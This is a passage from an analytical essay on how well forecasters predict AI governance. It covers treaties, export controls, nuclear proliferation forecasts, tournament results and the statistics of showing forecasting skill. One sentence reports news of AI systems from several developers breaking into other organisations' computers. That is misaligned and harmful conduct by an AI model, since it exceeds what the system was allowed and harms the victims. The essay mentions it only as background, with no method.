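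| US signs a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031 | Metaculus, 48 people | 5% | Open | 0.0025 | 0 |

On the eight resolved questions, the forecasters' average score is 0.06, better than the "no change" rule's 0.25. Their entire advantage comes from the two events that happened. The resolution of one is disputable, and the forecast for the other was made after the negotiators had reached their deal. On the remaining six questions, the rule scores perfectly and the forecasters average 0.005. They could not have beaten the rule on those six, because any probability above zero scores worse than the rule when the event doesn't happen.

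The probabilities look reasonable. They add up to 1.6 expected events across the eight questions, and two occurred. But eight questions, three of them about much the same treaty, are too few to establish calibration, and most of the forecasts date from a few weeks before the deadline.

The open questions for 2026 were harder because people answered them months in advance. If the three about American policy all resolve no, the forecasters will average 0.064 on them, against 0 for the rule. They would then have expected more binding action than governments took, but not much more, since their three forecasts add up to only 0.7 events.

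### What forecasters did not foresee in 2026

The year's main developments were a US–China dialogue and incident channel, an accord signed by six companies, and decisions by several developers to hold back models or training. None of the questions in the table covers these developments. The closest earlier forecast came from AI Pathways participants, who gave a 50% chance to a joint commitment by three leading developers. Small prediction markets elsewhere may have covered these events, particularly after journalists began reporting on them.

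There is little evidence that forecasters misjudged the events of 2026, because hardly anyone had asked them about those events in advance. Question writers asked mainly about treaties, laws and binding rules, which are easy to define and would matter a great deal. Governments and companies instead held talks, made requests and gave voluntary promises. Someone who read only these forecasts in January 2026 would have correctly expected no treaty and probably no binding federal law, but would have had no warning of how much else would happen.

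Some of this was foreseeable enough to ask forecasters about. American and Chinese officials held what Sandia National Laboratories calls their first official bilateral dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A question writer in 2025 could have asked whether they would hold another by the end of 2026. We can't know what forecasters would have predicted, but they could have started from the fact that there had been one meeting in the previous three years. The correct answer would have been yes.

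The company decisions would have been harder to anticipate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, yet in November it delayed training to improve its safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents between those dates in which AI systems from several developers broke into other organisations' computers. A forecaster relying on the text of Anthropic's policy would probably have thought a delay less likely after February.

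Another gap is the loosening of export controls. Both RAND questions covered only new or expanded controls. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 the US government loosened its controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China after a case-by-case review. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales. In November the government tightened the controls again with the remote-access rule. The only question in the table about loosening is Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026*, which requires the government to lift controls on current top chips, so a change like the one in January would not count.

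### How few questions concern survival

Of the 17 questions in the table, 15 are about whether a government will adopt or do something new. One is about enforcing an existing law, and one is partly about removing existing controls. None is about whether an arrangement will hold for a stated number of years.

A few questions without figures in the table come closer. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asks whether a court will issue an order against any part of California's law on frontier AI. President Trump had just created a task force to challenge state AI laws, so the threat was specific. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes* asks whether Congress will override such laws. Each question covers one way a law could fail, but California's legislators could also weaken the law themselves.

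The shortage matters because the "no change" rule, which did so well on treaties and statutes, would have done badly on some existing arrangements. Anyone who had predicted at the end of 2024 that the following would remain unchanged for two years would have been wrong every time:

- Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs, which Trump revoked in January 2025
- the ban on selling H200 chips to China, which the US government relaxed in January 2026
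- Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it removed in February 2026
- the starting dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the EU postponed in July 2026.

These four cases are not a fair sample. They are easy to remember because something changed, and a full count would include arrangements that stayed the same, such as the AI Act's bans on certain uses. They are also not independent, because a change of president explains at least two of them. But they are reason enough to doubt that a rule with a near-perfect record of predicting adoption would predict survival similarly well.

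No one has yet collected forecasts of whether an AI treaty would last, so users have to estimate that themselves. Metaculus forecasters gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2030. The estimates based on past treaties and pledges gave a hypothetical cap on training, already in force, a 37–50% chance of lasting five years with both sides complying. Multiplying the two gives about a 6–8% chance of a treaty by 2030 that then holds for five years. The 16% comes from 22 people whose forecasts can be scored in 2030, while the 37–50% depends on which past agreements one thinks an AI treaty resembles.

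## Whether such prediction is possible at all

Scholars whom Tetlock and colleagues call Radical Skeptics think nobody can forecast world politics more than a few years ahead, so they would consider an estimated 6–8% chance of a lasting US–China treaty falsely precise. Their opponents, the Moderate Meliorists, think that only some long-range questions are predictable and that only tests can show which.

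The sceptical argument about forecasting AI governance has five premises: outcomes depend on a few leaders and on luck; forecasts change the events they describe; governance depends on AI progress, which people forecast badly; experts on AI policy often want a particular result; and there are too few cases to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Each premise is partly true, but they limit forecasting in different ways. Forecasting is impossible if luck decides everything, but some forecasters may know a great deal even if there are too few cases to prove it.

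### Leaders and luck

Small events can have large consequences. A tiny error in measuring today's weather grows until the forecast is worthless within weeks, and a close election or a leader's illness can also ruin a political forecast. AI governance looks especially exposed to such events, since two presidents and the heads of a few companies made many of the important decisions of 2026. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in 1992 that the main theories of international relations had failed to foresee how the Cold War would end. Tetlock and colleagues also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis among those who give reasons to doubt political forecasts.

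A forecaster can do well without being able to predict chance events. Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to a structural engineer's. The engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can use the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations to estimate how fast the risk rises. The experts who made proliferation forecasts in 1988 and 1997 seem to have judged countries in a similar way, and they were fairly accurate even 25 years ahead.

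How far ahead anyone can see depends on how quickly the subject changes. Suppose a government either allows or bans some export, and each year there is a fixed chance $s$ that it switches from one policy to the other. The chance that the policy in $T$ years is the same as today's is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+(1-2s)^T\right]$$

| Yearly chance of a switch | Same policy in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 25 years |
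|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 55% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Knowing a policy's position today is almost useless after five years if the policy switches one year in four, but it still helps after 25 years if the policy switches one year in fifty. So there is no general limit of three or five years on prediction.

This reply applies to only some forecasts about AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change in 5–25% of cases over 25 years, or at most about 1% a year. Their results are little evidence that anyone can forecast American chip controls, which the government loosened in January 2026 and tightened in November. The rules for making law change much more slowly than chip controls do. President Kennedy (1963) reminded reporters in *The President's News Conference* that two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve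 a nuclear test ban treaty, and the same rule would apply to a formal treaty on AI. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that the Senate will approve no such treaty by 2030 than about which chips Nvidia will be allowed to sell next year.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy declined faster over time on topics where experts had no advantage at short range. This suggests that if a panel's AI policy specialists can't beat generalists on questions that resolve within a year, their ten-year forecasts deserve no extra weight.

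AI systems may soon provide some evidence of how much of the remaining error is luck. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts one of two patterns within a year or two. If the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI systems will level off once they roughly match them or do slightly better. Otherwise, AI systems will beat them easily. A plateau would be harder to interpret than a clear win, because people and AI systems could also get stuck at the same level if they rely on the same news.

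### Warnings that change the outcome

Kennedy said at the same press conference that "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him that at least eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel.

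By the end of 1975 only China had joined the declared nuclear powers. India had tested a nuclear device that it called peaceful, and Israel was widely thought to have an undeclared arsenal, so the total was seven at most. Governments had also concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The warnings may have been wrong, or they may have frightened governments into preventing what they described, in which case it would be unfair to count them as failures.

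Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviews six decades of forecasts of nuclear proliferation and gives good reasons to think many were wrong. Forecasters often counted the countries that could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether they wanted one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. But Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to, according to a 1962 study by Leonard Beaton and John Maddox.

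McNamara's memorandum rated China's motive for building nuclear weapons as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and those of the other five countries as low or unclear. Suppose, using invented figures, that these ratings meant chances of 90%, 60% and 40% for the first three countries and 15% for each of the other five. The expected number of new nuclear powers would then be about 2.7. On those figures, the headline number of eight was far too high even before anyone had negotiated a treaty. Two of the eight, China and Israel, had built weapons by 1973.

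Pessimism continued after the treaty came into force. In 1975 the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives. Only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build weapons. The analysts knew about the treaty, so its existence alone can't explain their error, although it may have worked better than they expected. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues instead that nuclear weapons spread slowly because most countries considered them a waste of money and talent. Yusuf puts more weight on American and Soviet promises to protect allies, which reduced the allies' need for their own weapons.

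Still, the warnings did affect policy. Kennedy used his figures to argue for a test ban, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial one that August. Yusuf concludes that the forecasts had a lasting influence on American policy, though in some periods policy went against the classified estimates. In the 1970s American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both on the CIA's list, to give up work that could have led to weapons. The forecasts of the 1960s probably failed more because they were wrong than because the warnings changed policy, but nobody can separate the two causes exactly, because nobody recorded beforehand how many nuclear states to expect with and without a treaty.

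Kennedy's forecast can't be scored for a related reason. He was discussing a ban that inspectors could verify, but the ban he got had no inspections and left underground testing legal. If that counts as success, the failure his forecast depended on never happened. If it doesn't, he would have been badly wrong had he given a probability instead of saying "may".

The early forecasters were better at predicting which countries would build nuclear weapons than how many would. McNamara's list included four of the six countries that have built them since he wrote it, missing Pakistan and North Korea. The list would have been a good guide for a government deciding where to send diplomats.

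A public forecast need not defeat itself if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose the chance that an AI agreement collapses is 60% if governments do nothing and 20% if they act to save it, and the chance that they act equals the published forecast $f$. The chance of collapse after publication is then

$$0.6-0.4f$$

Publishing a forecast of 60% would lower the real chance to 36%, but a published forecast of 43% would be accurate because the real chance would then be 43%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists whenever people's reactions vary smoothly with the number they read.

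A published forecast that stays correct after governments react to it may not exist if they react suddenly. Suppose governments act only when the forecast chance of collapse is 50% or more, and acting lowers the actual chance from 60% to 20%. No single published number can then be right, but a panel can publish the chance of collapse with and without action and let governments choose. For now this is a small problem for AI governance. Metaculus's forecast of a US–China treaty, made by 22 people, is unlikely to have influenced either government. If officials began to rely on such forecasts, a low one could also discourage negotiators from trying.

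### Forecasting the technology first

Anyone forecasting AI rules for 2031 must assume something about what AI will be able to do by then. The best test of how well people make such assumptions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and had incentives to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved.

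The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI models, and the last covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
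|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four results amount to little more than one surprise, because rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce.

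Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Raising every forecast of technical progress in response to the AI results would have made these errors worse.

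Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Members of the public were less accurate still, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule. Such rules are hard to beat when little changes, as was the case for many of these questions.

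Forecasters can protect a governance forecast from part of this error by making it conditional on AI progress. Suppose a treaty has a 30% chance if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow (invented figures). A panel that gives fast progress a 10% chance will put the treaty at 7.5%. If the right chance of fast progress was 50%, the treaty forecast should have been 17.5%. An error of 40 percentage points about the technology has become an error of 10 points about the treaty, because

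$$\text{error in the treaty forecast}=\text{error in the progress forecast}\times(30\%-5\%)$$

When fast progress becomes obvious, a government can switch to the 30% figure without waiting for a new study.

This works only if the conditional figures are good, and there is less evidence on whether they are. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI in 2025, yet governments began to act sooner than in the story, so the connection between technology and policy is evidently looser than *AI 2027* assumed. There is also no past case similar to a branch in which AI does most scientific research, so forecasters would have no base rate for it.

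The tournament's longer-range AI forecasts cannot be scored yet. Hadshar, who wrote up its results on AI timelines, reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The AI experts gave it 9%, but only five of them answered.

### Forecasters with a cause

Many people and organizations that forecast AI policy, including the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, are also trying to change it. An advocate might exaggerate the chance of a treaty to encourage supporters, or understate it to alarm them, so readers can't correct for advocacy by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

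Direct evidence of such bias is mixed, and people with a stake in a subject often know more about it. The proliferation experts in Tetlock and colleagues' study raised false alarms less often than non-experts. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts were less wrong about AI progress than the superforecasters, although a sceptic might suspect them of exaggerating their own field.

The worrying evidence is about forecasts of distant events. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the tournament participants most convinced of AI's dangers gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. One explanation is that people lean towards what they want to believe when they won't soon be proved wrong. But someone who honestly expected little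 harm in the next few years and a great deal later could give the same forecasts. The overestimates are more informative, since they suggest that these participants thought their own views were more common than they were.

If a whole profession shares a bias, comparing its members' forecasts won't reveal it. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American nuclear experts and policymakers have long held the same view of how weapons spread, which has limited the policies they consider. Averaging their forecasts would not remove an error they all share. Expert panels on AI treaties run the same risk when they recruit mostly from American and British think tanks.

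One remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with rival theories jointly design studies to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) reports an attempt with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts, gave this a 20% chance, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group changed its forecast much, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. In the larger tournament, both sides' forecasts had also changed little after four months of discussion with incentives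 to persuade.

Disagreement can still be useful if both sides put it on record. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought make public bets on divisive questions and state beforehand how far each result would change their minds, with a scorecard to track whether they keep their word. For example, an advocate might give an AI treaty a 40% chance and a sceptic 5%, while both agree that formal negotiations by 2028 are 90% likely if a treaty is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. Their estimates then imply a 54% chance of negotiations for the advocate and 33% for the sceptic.

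| | Advocate's chance of a treaty | Sceptic's chance of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 5% |
| If negotiations open | 67% | 14% |
| If they don't | 9% | 1% |

If negotiations open, the two people's estimates end up further apart in percentage points than before, even though both have reasoned correctly. The bet is useful because the advocate can't keep saying 40% if 2028 passes without talks.

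### Too few cases to show skill

Suppose that events of some kind happen 20% of the time. One forecaster always says 20% and another always says 10%. When an event happens, the better forecaster's Brier score is lower by $0.81-0.64=0.17$. When it doesn't, the better forecaster's score is higher by $0.04-0.01=0.03$. The average advantage is

$$0.2\times0.17-0.8\times0.03=0.01$$

The advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of

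$$(0.17+0.03)\times\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}=0.08$$

The standard error of the average over $n$ independent questions is $0.08/\sqrt{n}$. An advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors when $\sqrt{n} = 16$, or $n = 256$. Even with that many questions, a test using this threshold would miss a true advantage of 0.01 about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 500 questions.

In general, if the true rate is $q$ and the worse forecaster is wrong by $d$, the number of questions needed is

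$$n=\frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

| Worse forecaster's answer (true rate 20%) | Average disadvantage | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0025 | 1,024 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 256 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 29 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 8 |

The sceptics are therefore right about small differences and wrong about large ones. Nobody will soon establish whether 10% or 20% was the better forecast for AI treaties. But a commentator who keeps saying that a treaty is 80% likely, when such treaties happen 20% of the time, would be exposed after about eight independent questions. (The estimate is rough with so few.)

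Comparing many forecasters at once requires more questions. If 527 entrants were all exactly as good as a simple baseline, about 13 would still appear to beat it at two standard errors. Ruling that out takes a gap of about 3.9 standard errors, which would require almost 1,000 questions in the first example. *The copier line*, a 2026 analysis of the ForecastBench contest, ran 527 such tests and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, no entrant clearly beat the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute had claimed in July that AI models now matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objected that the superforecasters' scores came from a single round of forecasts in July 2024. Experts disagree about who is winning even in a contest designed to measure skill, so a handful of AI laws and treaties won't show who forecasts best.

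Only eight of the AI governance questions in the previous section's table have resolved. If eight more resolved every two years, it would take 62 years to reach 256. Writing more questions wouldn't solve this, because few governments and companies matter and their decisions are connected. A single change of president can alter American export controls, the talks with China and the prospects for a federal law. By the formula used earlier for role-play games, if the results of any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, a thousand questions carry only as much information as about 20 independent ones.

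Old forecasts can't supply the missing evidence either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined past long-range forecasts and found that they were often worded too imprecisely to score. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still collects the figures it refers to.

The record is too short to show whether such forecasting works or is worthless. With eight resolved questions, a skilled group and an unskilled one could easily have similar scores.

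When a question will take a long time to resolve, the usual remedy is to ask about intermediate steps. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a new generation of tournaments meant to keep forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while they address much longer-term dangers. For an AI treaty, a panel could ask whether both governments will name negotiators, publish a draft, agree on a method of inspection, and sign, each by a given date. These questions resolve sooner and show whether a forecaster understands how the negotiations work.

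Multiple questions about the same agreement add less evidence than their number suggests, because their results are correlated. If five possible agreements each provide ten questions, and results within the same agreement have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 questions provide about as much evidence as 14 independent ones. That is more than five but far fewer than 256.

A step also has to be a sign of the final outcome, and deciding whether it is one requires a judgement about the distant future. Forecasters may predict every meeting of the US–China dialogue correctly and still be wrong about whether meetings lead to a treaty. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100, so a good short-range record did not favour either side of the long-range dispute. More of the tournament's questions will resolve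 in 2030, allowing a first comparison with accuracy at five to eight years.

Panels could collect independent cases faster by adding questions about agreements on other subjects, such as plastics, pandemics and cybercrime, which depend on different ministries and often different countries. A few hundred such questions could show who forecasts international agreements well. Applying the results to AI would still require assuming that the skill carries over, and it may not, since proliferation-style expertise gave no advantage on the border questions.
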